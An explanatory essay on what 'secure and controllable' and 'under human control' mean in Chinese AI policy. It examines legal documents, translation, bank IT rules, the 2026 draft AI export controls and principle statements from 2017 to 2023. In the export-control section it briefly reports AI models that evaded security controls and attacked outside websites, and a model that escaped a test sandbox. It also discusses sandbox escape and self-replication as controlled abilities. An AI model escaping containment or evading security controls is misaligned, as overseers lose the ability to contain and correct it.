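# "Secure and Controllable" AI in Chinese Official Documents: Human Control, Party Control and National Control

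## Who writes China's AI documents and what their key words mean

"Secure and controllable" (安全可控, *anquan kekong*) is a set phrase in Chinese official writing about technology. Officials applied it to imported computer equipment before they applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). In texts on AI, it often appears near a second demand, that AI must always remain under human control. Neither phrase identifies the controller, so the two may express different ideas even though they look alike in English.

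Xi Jinping, China's president and the general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In one paragraph of his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026), he called for AI that is "secure and controllable" and "always under human control". He did not say which humans. He could have meant the user, the company's engineers, a government regulator, the Party, or humankind as a whole. The paragraph starts with the risks of AI and ends with rivalry between states, as Xi complains about countries that overstretch the idea of national security.

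How much such a phrase binds anyone depends on the kind of document it stands in.

### From Party decisions to voluntary frameworks

Decisions of the Party's Central Committee carry the most political weight. In July 2024 the Committee's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy about once every five years, called on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) thought this clause could be consequential because it appeared in a Plenum decision, though the leaders did not specify which threats they meant or what oversight they wanted. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, gives much less weight to a September 2021 text by an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology, which asked that AI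 always be under human control but was soft law from a single ministry. That demand became a position of the top leadership only in October 2023, when Xi included it in his Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles for all governments.

Leaders' speeches work in much the same way. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) treats Xi's speeches as an authoritative source of general policy direction, although he takes no direct part in day-to-day policymaking. Regulators cannot fine a company under a speech or a plenum decision, but these texts influence policy because ministry officials are typically Party members and follow the direction set by the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's innermost leadership. Some bodies, such as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and generative AI,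 are both state agencies and Party offices. This arrangement is usually called the "Party-state" for short.

Article 3 of China's Cybersecurity Law openly states that cybersecurity work "upholds the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party", in the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University (*Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). A government notice on network protection, in DigiChina's *Translation*, lists "relevant Party Center documents and the Cybersecurity Law" as the sources of the country's basic protection systems, with the Party documents first.

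Scholars disagree about how closely the Party steers the detail of AI rules. Qiao-Franco and van Beek find that neither Xi nor the Party seems to intervene in specifics. They argue that technical, economic and social considerations drive the drafting, and that references to Xi's slogans mostly signal loyalty to the general line. A Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy since 2017 describes a larger role for the leadership, which relaxes control when it thinks China is behind in technology and reasserts ideological control when it feels strong. The drafting of the 2023 rules on generative AI fits either view. In April of that year the CAC published a draft requiring all training data and outputs to be true, accurate, objective and diverse, which no developer could have achieved. Scholars objected in print, large companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly, and the CAC's final version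 in July was softer. Outsiders can therefore change a rule, but in this case they did so while the leadership wanted to catch up with ChatGPT, and the CAC kept control over content.

Texts with formal legal force come below the Party texts. The National People's Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets out the main kinds: laws, administrative regulations, local regulations and rules. The National People's Congress (the legislature) and its Standing Committee pass laws. The State Council (the cabinet) issues administrative regulations, which rank below laws and don't need the legislature's approval. Ministries and agencies such as the CAC issue rules, which rank below administrative regulations.

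China has been slow to pass a general AI law. The State Council's work plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft, but by April 2025, according to Qiao-Franco and van Beek, it had become a lower priority than the country's economic troubles. In October 2025 the legislature added an article on AI, Article 20, to the Cybersecurity Law. The article places no duties on developers. In it, the state promises to support research, training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen "risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision".

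The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms (2021), deepfakes (2022) and generative AI (2023) rank lower, but companies that break them can face fines and other penalties, often under the Cybersecurity Law and two data laws. Several ministries may sign such a rule together, and insiders read the order of signatures as a measure of influence. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, signed the 2023 rules second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies.

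The grand titles of State Council plans and opinions can mislead. Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe the strategic ones as "wish lists". The best known, the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, set a goal of world leadership in AI by 2030 but contained no concrete measures for reaching it. Ministries and provinces have a good deal of freedom in working out the measures.

National standards are technical documents on how to build, test or label something. The State Council's standardisation department and other agencies organise the work, and a committee known as TC260 drafts the standards on cybersecurity, including many on AI. Mandatory standards have the prefix GB and recommended ones GB/T. Articles 11 and 24 of the Cybersecurity Law oblige network operators and suppliers to meet the mandatory requirements. Recommended standards are not binding by themselves, but they can gain force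 when a regulator tests against them. A public generative AI service must complete a filing (备案) with regulators before launch, and Alex Colville notes in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that the developer must pass the CAC's standards to do so. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) finds it unclear how far companies follow the standards after that, given the rush to develop new models.

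Frameworks, pledges and diplomatic initiatives have the least force and carry no penalties. The most important for AI is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, with versions in 2024, 2025 and 2026. TC260 wrote the first version to add substance to Xi's 2023 Initiative. It released that version in English as well as Chinese, which is rare for the committee, so it clearly had foreign readers in mind. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the second version as a comprehensive account of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI risks, a description that suits the whole series. The Framework is therefore useful for learning what experts worry about, but it is poor evidence of what companies must do.

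This ladder is a simplification. Legal rank, political weight and practical effect do not match neatly, and texts at every level borrow from one another. *China's Cybersecurity Law One Year On*, an earlier study of the same regulatory system, describes an interconnected matrix rather than "a tidy hierarchy". Still, a reader should draw different conclusions from the words "under human control" depending on whether they appear in a ministry committee's ethics paper, a binding rule or a speech by Xi.

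### Safety, security and control in Chinese

The word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety and security. Chinese speakers use it for food that is safe to eat and for a state that is secure from its enemies, and context shows which is meant. English translators have to choose. In his July 2026 speech, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Xi (2026) asked: 当算法参与决策，安全如何保障？ The official English is "How to ensure security when algorithm is part of decision making?" A second version, which an AI model drafted and the newsletter Sinocism edited, translates the end of the question as "how is safety to be guaranteed?" Both are correct, but a reader of the first is likely to think of attackers, leaks and threats to the state, while a reader of the second will more likely imagine an algorithm making a bad decision by itself, such as refusing a patient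 treatment.

The translation of 安全 can vary even within one document. Later in the speech Xi used the older formula 安全、可靠、可控, literally "safe, reliable and controllable", but the official English is "safe, secure and controllable", which translates 安全 as two words and drops "reliable". For this reason some analysts, including Sheehan, write "safety/security" wherever the Chinese is ambiguous.

Context can often settle the meaning, as in Sheehan's reading of the 2024 plenum decision. The clause on AI appears in the public safety subsection of the part on national security, near food and drug safety, biosafety and disaster relief. Content from generative AI comes up briefly in a separate section. Sheehan concludes that 安全 here refers to large-scale threats to the public, not to chatbot output. The official follow-up was less clear. One explainer listed risks to jobs, privacy and international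 norms, while an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called for research on frontier safety technology.

Colville looks at other texts and reaches a different conclusion. In December 2024 the main Chinese AI companies signed a pledge on 人工智能安全, which the English version rendered as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took it as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers share a concern about catastrophic risks. Colville compares the pledge with the CAC's March 2025 standards on generative AI, which put violations of "core socialist values" first in a list of 31 risks, and notes that ten of the 17 signatories contributed to those standards. He infers that the companies understand 安全 primarily as political security. The inference is fair for the standards but weaker for the pledge, because a company that helps write a censorship standard may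 also fear a model that escapes its developers, and 安全 can cover both fears. Its meaning is best settled text by text.

可控 (*kekong*) combines 可, "can be", and 控, "control". It describes something that can be controlled but doesn't identify who can control it. The Chinese text of the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs adds a suffix to form 可控性, "controllability", which it lists with safety, reliability and fairness as a quality of the technology.

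When drafters do supply a controller, it may not be the one a foreign reader expects. Standardization Administration of China's *Information Security Technology* (2018), a recommended standard for evaluating whether IT products are 安全可控, gives the control to the user, and divides it into three rights:

- control over one's own data, which the supplier may not take without authorisation;
- control over the product, which the supplier may not operate remotely without authorisation;
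- free choice of product, so that the supplier may not exploit the user's dependence by forcing updates, withdrawing support or cutting off supply.

Here the danger is the vendor. Nothing in these three rights concerns a machine that acts on its own.

自主可控 (*zizhu kekong*) begins with the word for "self-determined" and is usually translated as "indigenous and controllable". It adds the requirement that the technology's design and supply be in Chinese hands, so that no foreign state can cut it off. On paper this is a stronger demand than 安全可控, since a foreign product could in principle meet the 2018 standard, but officials have blurred the difference in practice. USITO, which represents American technology companies in China, reports in *CAC Speaks About PRC Cybersecurity Law* that in November 2016 a CAC director-general, Zhao Zeliang, equated "indigenous and controllable" with "secure and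 reliable" and "secure and trustworthy". He said the terms applied only to products for critical infrastructure that might affect national security and that none was a trade barrier, but foreign companies were not reassured.

失控 (*shikong*) is the opposite of 可控. 失 means "lose", and Chinese speakers use 失控 for a skidding car or an unruly crowd as well as for a machine. In his July 2026 speech, Xi called for continually improving measures against it. The official English translation is "loss of control", the term AI researchers use for cases where a system acts outside anyone's direction. Neither 失控 nor 可控 specifies whose control is meant.

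### Three questions to ask of a text

The phrase "secure and controllable" does not specify who has control, what they control, or which danger they are guarding against. The answers separate human control, Party control and national control, which Chinese documents often do not distinguish.

| | Who controls | What they control | Against which danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control (人类控制) | People, whoever they are | An AI system, which they can direct, correct and stop | A system that acts outside anyone's direction |
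| Party control | The Chinese Communist Party | What AI systems say and do, and the bodies that build and run them | Content or organisations that threaten the Party's rule |
| National control | The Chinese state | AI technology and its supply, which the state can secure, withhold or direct | Other states that could cut off, exploit or outmatch China |

Of the three kinds of control, human control is deliberately the broadest in who can hold it. A chatbot is under human control if a teenager can switch it off, and also if only a security ministry can. The phrase "under human control" is therefore compatible with almost any political system and does not by itself specify who is in charge.

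In the 2018 standard, the controller is the user, the object is an IT product, and the danger is the supplier, so the text as written fits none of the three rows. If the user is a Chinese state bank, its rights under the standard come close to national control when the supplier is American, but are ordinary customer protection when the supplier is Chinese.

The three kinds of control can also overlap in one act. A Party official who orders engineers to shut down a malfunctioning model exercises both human control and party control. Either can also exist without the other. A chatbot that declines to discuss Taiwan because the filing rules require it is under party control, whether or not its user can stop it mid-sentence. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with limited direction) is under human control if its user can halt it, even if no Party body has ever looked at what it does.

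## Control by the nation: from bank computers to AI export rules

National control is the oldest of these meanings. Around 2013, China's large banks ran much of their core business on IBM servers, Oracle databases and EMC storage, all American products. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed how widely the agency spied through commercial networks. Chinese officials feared that the US government could use these products to spy on Chinese banks, or order the suppliers to stop selling or servicing them.

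### The bank rules of 2014

In September 2014 the China Banking Regulatory Commission and three other central agencies told banks to move to "secure and controllable" information technology. From 2015 each bank was to raise the share of such technology by at least 15 per cent a year, to reach at least 75 per cent in 2019. A second document, in December, defined what would count for each product. Depending on the product, a supplier had to file its source code (the human-readable text of a program) with the regulator, accept security testing, show that it held Chinese intellectual property, or run research and service centres in China.

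Foreign suppliers objected to the tests more than to the aim. Source code is often a software company's most valuable secret, and a regulator that holds it could leak it to a local competitor or search it for weaknesses. The intellectual property test had little to do with whether a product was safe, and it favoured Chinese vendors. In January 2015 American business associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce, complained in a letter to the Party's leading group on cybersecurity, which Xi chaired. Michael Froman, then the US Trade Representative, said the rules were about protectionism, not security. In April 2015 the banking regulator suspended the rules pending revision.

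The rules show how the answer to who controls a "controllable" system can change. On paper, the bank was to gain control over its own systems, but the source code went to the regulator rather than the bank. Proving that a system was controllable would therefore have given a state body new powers to inspect both the supplier and the bank.

The suspension ended the quota, but the government kept the idea behind it. On 1 July 2015 the legislature's Standing Committee passed the National Security Law, which uses both official phrases in adjacent articles. Article 24 commits the state to faster development of "indigenous and controllable" high technology in important fields. Article 25 sets the goal of making core network technology, critical infrastructure, and important information systems and data "secure and controllable". The law sets no percentages or product tests, so foreign suppliers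 could not tell from it what they would have to show. This was the background to the CAC's 2016 assurance that the terms were not a trade barrier.

Xi shifted the emphasis towards supply. In April 2016 he told a meeting on cybersecurity that the country's greatest hidden danger was that others controlled its core technology. Two years later the US Commerce Department barred American companies from selling parts to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and within weeks ZTE had halted its main operations. Inspecting source code could not have protected ZTE, because nothing was wrong with the parts. The only remedy for that danger is a supplier that a foreign government cannot command, which is what "indigenous and controllable" means.

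### The same word in AI policy

Xi applied the formula to AI on 25 April 2025, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's leading body of about two dozen officials. He called for a concentrated effort on advanced chips and basic software, and for an "indigenous and controllable" base of AI hardware and software that work together. In the same speech he asked for laws, ethical rules, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable".

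可控 therefore appears twice in one speech, referring to control over two different things. In the first use, the danger is that a foreign government will withhold chips, and the remedy is to make them in China. In the second, the danger comes from the AI itself or from how someone uses it. Solving one problem does not solve the other, since a model that runs entirely on Chinese chips can still cause harm, and a safe model can depend on chips from Nvidia. TC260's Framework nonetheless lists both supply cut-offs and dangers from the models as risks of AI.

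By 2026 China also had AI technology that others wanted. Analysts in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report by the state newspaper Global Times, say China used to rely on imported technology and now both imports and exports it. For a country in that position, controllability can also mean keeping technology from leaving.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

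On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology jointly proposed, in Announcement No. 48, to add 40 technologies to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Companies may not export a prohibited technology and need a licence to export a restricted one.

The catalogue dates from 2001, and the government has used it before to keep technology that a foreign state or company wanted. In 2020 it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). In 2025 it added battery manufacturing. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* interprets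 that addition as a sign of confidence that China led the world in the field.

Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订*, a Beijing law firm's guide for AI companies, count six AI items for prohibition and 17 for restriction. The itemised list in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), with some thresholds from Chinese and press accounts, reduces to these groups:

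| Technology | Proposed treatment | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| AI that writes, adapts and disguises malicious code | Prohibited | Meets set success rates and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems |
| Large models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service | Prohibited | No size threshold |
| High-performance AI agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government | Prohibited | Meets the performance levels set for agents |
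| Deepfake verification for China's cross-border data | Prohibited | At least 95% accuracy and recall |
| Other deepfake detection | Restricted | At least 98% accuracy and recall |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Restricted | Meets set benchmarks |
| Voice identification; translation of Chinese and minority languages | Restricted | Meets set performance levels |
| Large models trained on "important data" and offered as a service | Restricted | Two exemptions |
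| Core technology of leading large models | Restricted | Any one of three thresholds |
| AI agent technology | Restricted | Meets set levels of planning, cooperation, tool use or game play |
| Design of AI chips and memory chips | Restricted | For AI chips, 14-nanometre or finer processes, or advanced packaging |
| Technology for linking and managing AI computing clusters | Restricted | More than 10,000 accelerator cards |

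"Core data" and "important data" are legal grades, and core data is the higher one. Colville, now an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes core data as information whose leak could do particularly serious harm to political security, the economy or the public interest. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that a model can fall under these items even if the raw data never leaves China, because the ministries treat exporting a model as also exporting what it learned from the data. The important-data item does not cover a model if the important data was legally public. It also does not apply if the important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training set, did not substantially improve research capability in the field, and does not reappear in the outputs, provided the developer has taken the necessary security measures.

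The item on leading models matters most to the well-known Chinese laboratories. It covers the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), important checkpoints saved along the way, source code, architecture, and methods for training the model or running it faster. The Straits Times' report, which came from Bloomberg, ran the two-trillion-parameter test together with the important-data test, but the two law firms treat them as separate items, and on their reading a very large model needs a licence whatever its training data. Any one of these three thresholds is enough:

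- at least 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) in training;
- at least two trillion parameters, the count of a model's learned numbers;
- a place in the world's top ten at the time of export.

The compute threshold is currently the least demanding of the three for Chinese companies. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. It also notes that the same threshold appears in President Biden's 2023 order on AI and in California's AI safety law SB 53.

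The parameter threshold already covers several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Chinese laboratories are short of computing power, so they often build "mixture of experts" models, which are large but use only a small part of their parameters for each task. Such models have many parameters relative to the computation used to train them. Parameter count is therefore a more informative measure of Chinese models than operation count, although a developer could design a model to stay just below the threshold.

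The top-ten threshold is the vaguest. The ministries name no ranking body, and the rankings may cover overall performance, specialised ability, number of calls worldwide, safety, training efficiency "or others". ChinaTalk concludes that a place on any one list could be enough to meet the threshold. A cheap, popular model could then need a licence because many foreigners use it.

The ministries' rules for agents use numerical thresholds that roughly measure autonomy. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*, an agent's planning technology is restricted if it can split a job into a chain of 20 or more subtasks with 80 per cent accuracy and complete 90 per cent of them. Separate thresholds apply to systems of 60 or more cooperating agents and to agents that handle 200 or more outside tools. Another threshold, for fast decisions in contests,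 applies to systems that beat 90 per cent of humans on standard game benchmarks. 荣 thinks this test is aimed at military uses but could also cover the engines behind game-playing AI from Tencent and NetEase.

### How a model can leave China

Whether a company needs a licence depends on how the model reaches its foreign users. A spokesperson for the Commerce Ministry answered questions about this on the day of the announcement, in a text that the technology site IT之家 reproduced. The deciding point, the spokesperson said, is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. For a model above one of the three thresholds, the cases come out as follows:

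- Foreign customers use the model through an app, a website or an API (a connection through which other programs send it requests), or run a light version on their own devices. The controls do not apply.
- The Chinese company installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad. This is an export, but it may qualify for an automatic licence.
- The company hands the full model to a foreign customer to run on the customer's servers. This is an export and needs an ordinary licence.
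- The company publishes the weights for anyone to download. The release qualifies for an automatic licence, and technology that is already public falls outside the controls.

The last case has drawn the most attention abroad, because Chinese companies won much of their foreign following with open-weight models. The spokesperson said that under automatic licensing, a company could in practice export as soon as it reported the export. Colville is less sure, because China has no established procedure for automatic technology licences, and automatic licences for goods usually take ten working days. He expects open releases to continue, with the ministries mainly watching, but thinks the ministries have given themselves the means to delay or block a release later.

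His example is DeepInfer, a system for running AI models more efficiently, which DeepSeek published four days after the announcement. It speeds up a DeepSeek model that then ranked first on OpenRouter, a service that ranks models by use. The draft restricts inference acceleration as part of a leading model's core technology, so DeepSeek might need a licence to publish such a tool under the final rules. In the short term, however, ChinaTalk sees an incentive for companies to publish before the rules become final, because public technology is exempt.

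The rules are stricter for prohibited items. Akin says the automatic licences are available only for restricted AI technologies, while the exemption for public technology covers both the prohibited and restricted lists. A malicious-code system already on the internet would therefore be exempt, but a company apparently could not get permission to publish a new one.

One part of the announcement took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register with the Commerce Ministry before it exports any of the 40 technologies, and this includes exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. Four events trigger the duty:

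1. the transfer of ownership of the technology abroad;
2. permission for someone abroad to use technology held in China;
3. a change that puts the technology's owner or actual controller in foreign hands;
4. any other case the ministry specifies.

Companies must judge for themselves whether a technology falls on the list. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns them not to confuse registration with a licence. ChinaTalk found no precedent for a registration requirement in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and thinks the ministries want better data before they decide what to license.

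The background to the third trigger is the case of Manus, a startup that built AI agents in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December, the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion, and Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. The office for reviewing foreign investment banned the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. The government had to rely on investment review in that case. ChinaTalk argues that under the new catalogue a similar sale would need an export licence, even if the company had moved to Singapore. The risk in the Manus case was that the state would lose control of a company, not that people would lose control of an AI system.

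### After the comments closed

The ministries took comments until 15 November. Two days later, Ding and Anderson's Bloomberg report, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, said that Tencent had cut the offensive cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It also said that Alibaba had launched the newest version of its flagship Qwen series without releasing the weights.

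The timing is weak evidence that the draft had an effect. Z.AI had already carried out security reviews before it published GLM-5.3 in August, two months ahead of the announcement. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, gave his own reason in November, saying that models were nearing the point where their cyber and biological abilities could do real harm. The security company CrowdStrike had also reported that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Alibaba may have had commercial reasons to keep its weights private. The draft does add another reason to keep models closed, because access through an API needs no licence and so involves less paperwork than releasing an open model.

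The ministries had not finalised the catalogue when the law firms wrote about it. On 20 November, Akin said that neither the list of technologies nor the list of activities requiring registration was final. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes the revision as a proposal.

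### Does an export ban keep AI under human control?

The Commerce Ministry's first reason for the AI controls was to keep the technology "secure and controllable". In its full argument, carried by the state news agency Xinhua, the ministry said AI capable of writing malicious code could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Non-state actors or malicious entities that obtained it might harm the security of both China and humankind. The government therefore manages such technology to prevent misuse and to ensure that AI "remains under human control", in the English version printed by The Straits Times.

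The conclusion does not follow from the earlier steps, which all concern people who use AI to do harm. A gang that points a hacking model at a power grid has the model under human control, because its members direct it and can stop it. The ministry needs a further premise. It could take "human" to mean the responsible authorities, in which case the argument works but becomes an argument for national control phrased as human control. Or it could add that an attack tool might escape the attackers' own control.

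The second premise has real support. Colville reports that the prohibited cyber item covers the ability to escape a sandbox (a closed test environment) and to self-replicate, abilities a system would need to get away from its operators. The fear was also topical. Ding and Anderson mention the American models that evaded security controls and attacked outside websites in the summer of 2026, and the escape of Kimi K3 from a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Kimi K3 did not then attack other companies' sites.

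An export rule applies only to what leaves the country, so it does not stop a Chinese laboratory from building a self-replicating hacking system or running it badly at home. It can limit how many copies run in places where the developer can no longer switch them off, and this is the strongest argument for the ministry's wording. Some of the exemptions fit that argument well, because a company that serves a model through an API, or from its own cloud abroad, can still correct it or shut it down.

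The same exemptions would also suit a government that only wanted to protect trade secrets, since a customer who uses an API never sees the weights. Other cases distinguish the two aims better. Publishing a model's weights gives up the developer's power to stop it permanently, because anyone can then copy and modify it. If human control were the main concern, this should be the hardest way to export a model, but the draft makes it one of the easiest, at least for restricted models. A government that wants foreigners to adopt Chinese AI has good reason to allow it. The spokesperson also promised easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China launched, which Sinocism calls an explicit carrot for joining. Membership has no obvious bearing on whether a country's engineers can keep a model under control.

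The items differ in how directly they bear on loss of control, and the malicious-code item does so most directly. The agent item is partly related, because a system that completes 20 steps alone can do more without a person watching. But such a system is also a better product, and none of the thresholds that 荣 reports measures whether a person can interrupt it. The compute threshold for leading models could serve as a rough proxy for dangerous abilities, as it does in California. But no released Chinese model is known to reach it, so size and rank decide which models the item covers today, and a rank by number of users measures commercial success.

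Chips and clusters have the weakest link to human control. The ministry would restrict only the designs, and has said that products made with the listed technologies stay outside the controls. A foreign buyer could still purchase finished Chinese AI chips in bulk and train whatever it liked, so the controls are hard to defend as a way of keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands by limiting computing power. The buyer would need a licence to acquire the knowledge of how to make the chips. ChinaTalk classes the controls on chips, clusters and leading models as mainly protecting intellectual property, and those on training data, cyber abilities and minority languages as matters of state security. It adds that Xi does not keep the two apart, since he said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security.

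Commentators in China have been fairly open about the national side of the policy. 荣 describes a new stage of AI governance that puts "technology sovereignty" first, and treats the control list as a bargaining chip in international AI negotiations. The analysts in Global Times speak of preventing an outflow of core technologies, a concern that, like 荣's, does not depend on AI acting by itself.

The spokesperson's answer on the background to the whole revision is similarly ambiguous. The spokesperson said China manages these exports to guard against 技术失控, "technology out of control", and against improper diffusion. The sentence covers AI, biomedicine and solar power together. A pathogen can escape from a laboratory, and an AI agent may escape from a sandbox, but a process for making thin solar wafers can only be "out of control" in the sense that its owners no longer control who has it.

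## What the principle documents mean by human control

The Chinese phrase demanding human control, 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 ("ensure that AI is always under human control"), has not changed since 2021. It appears word for word in the ethical norms of 2021, the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 and Xi's speech of July 2026. The surrounding text has changed, including who must do what.

Before 2021, drafters asked only that AI be "controllable". The table sets out the six main statements of principle.

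| Date | Issuer and document | Phrase | Who controls | Danger named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council, New Generation AI Development Plan | 安全、可靠、可控发展, "safe, reliable, and controllable development" | Not stated; government supervises | Effects on jobs, law, ethics, privacy, social stability and international norms |
| June 2019 | Expert committee, Governance Principles | 安全可控, "Safety and Controllability" | Not stated; duties fall on "all stakeholders" | Interference with systems, misuse, risks of more advanced AI |
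| September 2021 | The same committee, Ethical Norms | "Ensure that AI is always under human control" | "Humans", with rights that suit a single user | None in the clause itself |
| October 2023 | Chinese government, Global AI Governance Initiative | The same sixteen characters | "Humans"; developers must ensure it | Risks that are hard to foresee; misuse by terrorists, extremists and crime groups |
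| July 2025 | World AI Conference, Global AI Governance Action Plan | "security and controllability" | Not stated; the plan is for "all parties" | Misuse and abuse |
| July 2026 | Xi, speech in Shanghai | The same sixteen characters | "Humans"; Xi addresses "all countries" | Inherent and secondary risks, misuse, loss of control |

### Controllability as a property, 2017 to 2019

In its 2017 AI development plan, the State Council was mainly concerned with the course of AI development and its effects on society. The Chinese text uses 可控 ("controllable") in three places. The first follows a warning that AI may change the structure of employment, strain law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. The second is in a slogan about leading in theory and holding the commanding heights in technology while "applications are secure and controllable", as translated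 in DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017). The third is in a passage on supervision, where the State Council tells officials to watch AI's effects on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term, to keep AI development within controllable bounds.

None of these dangers involves a machine that disobeys. The implied controller is the government, which is to hold designers accountable and supervise how people use the products. Two other passages come closer to the later debate. "Human in the loop" appears in a list of research topics, but as a way to combine human and machine abilities for better results. The State Council also asked for international study of 机器人异化, "robot alienation", without explaining the term.

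The same plan gave AI a role in controlling people. The State Council expected AI systems to track changes in what groups of people think and feel, and to take the initiative in deciding how to respond, which would make AI "irreplaceable" for social stability. A strict reading of the later clause on human control would be hard to reconcile with that expectation.

The office in charge of carrying out the plan then set up an expert committee, the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, which published the eight *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* on 17 June 2019. The fifth is headed 安全可控. In the official English version, it calls for steady improvement in the "transparency, interpretability, reliability, and controllability" of AI systems, so that people can audit, supervise, trace and trust them. Controllability here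 is a quality of a product, like reliability, and an engineer could in principle test for it without asking who will use the system. For more advanced AI, the committee called for research into the risks so that AI would always benefit humanity, which is a different aim from keeping it under control.

The sixth principle shows how loosely the committee used the word "human". The Chinese version calls for protecting 人类知情权, literally "humankind's right to know", when people use AI. 人类 normally means the human species, but the official translators took it to mean the people affected by a particular product. They wrote that "users of AI products and services and other stakeholders" should learn of the risks in advance.

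### A right to refuse, leave or stop, 2021

The committee's Ethical Norms of 25 September 2021 use 人类 in the same way, but with far more at stake. The fourth of six basic norms has the heading 可控可信, "controllability and trustworthiness". In the translation in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), humans are to have full power to make their own decisions, together with these rights:

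- to accept or reject a service that AI provides;
- to withdraw from an interaction with AI at any time;
- to terminate the operation of an AI system at any time.

The sixteen characters come next and conclude the list. Human control in 2021 therefore meant choices that ordinary people could make, such as a patient asking for a human doctor or a customer leaving a chatbot. "Terminate" is slightly too strong a translation of 中止, which means to halt something partway, since something halted may start again.

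The three rights differ in how many people they affect. Refusing or leaving a service affects one person, but halting a system may cut it off for everyone who depends on it. The committee seems to have noticed this, because the full Chinese text gives suppliers different duties for different rights. Under Article 16, suppliers should give users a simple way to leave the AI mode of a product. Under Article 19, people who use AI should respect others' right not to. No article calls for suppliers to give every user a stop button, but under Article 17 they should be ready to help 相关主体 ("relevant parties") intervene in a system "in accordance with laws and regulations". That term would cover a regulator, and might cover a corporate customer or a court.

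The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time* linked the emphasis on user rights to the government's campaign to rein in large technology companies. On that reading, the 2021 clause was meant to guard against companies that leave their customers no choice. The protection was weak, however. CSET points out that the committee set out no means of enforcement and no punishments, and under Article 23 the committee interprets its own norms.

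The heading 可控可信 reappeared when ministries later drafted rules on ethics reviews for AI, under which companies, universities and hospitals are responsible for reviewing their own projects. According to the Shanghai newspaper *Xinmin Evening News* in October 2025, Article 15 of the draft made 可控可信 one of five things that reviewers should examine. The newspaper's summary of the criteria covers data quality, sound design, robustness, continuous monitoring and logs that allow an organisation to trace a fault to a person, but omits the earlier rights to refuse or leave. A final trial version followed in April 2026. According to the summary in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, such reviewers must confirm that a technology neither endangers human lives nor undermines the "Communist Party-led social order".

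### Humanity keeps control, 2023 to 2025

The Chinese text of the Global AI Governance Initiative, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls on 研发主体, the organisations that research and develop AI, to ensure that AI is always under human control. The same sentence calls on them to make AI easier to interpret and predict, improve the truthfulness and accuracy of data, and build technology that people can audit, supervise, trace and trust.

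The last four qualities match the 2019 list word for word, and the human-control clause matches 2021. In effect, the text joins the engineering goals of the 2019 document to the closing words of the 2021 document, but leaves out the rights that had explained those words. The clause gained political weight but lost most of its detail, and control changed from something a user could exercise into something a developer must guarantee on behalf of humankind.

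Part of the reason may simply be the audience. The Initiative is a proposal to governments, and governments do not usually negotiate over how a customer leaves a chatbot. But the drafters did go into detail about the rights of states:

- Suppliers of AI to another country should respect its sovereignty and obey its laws.
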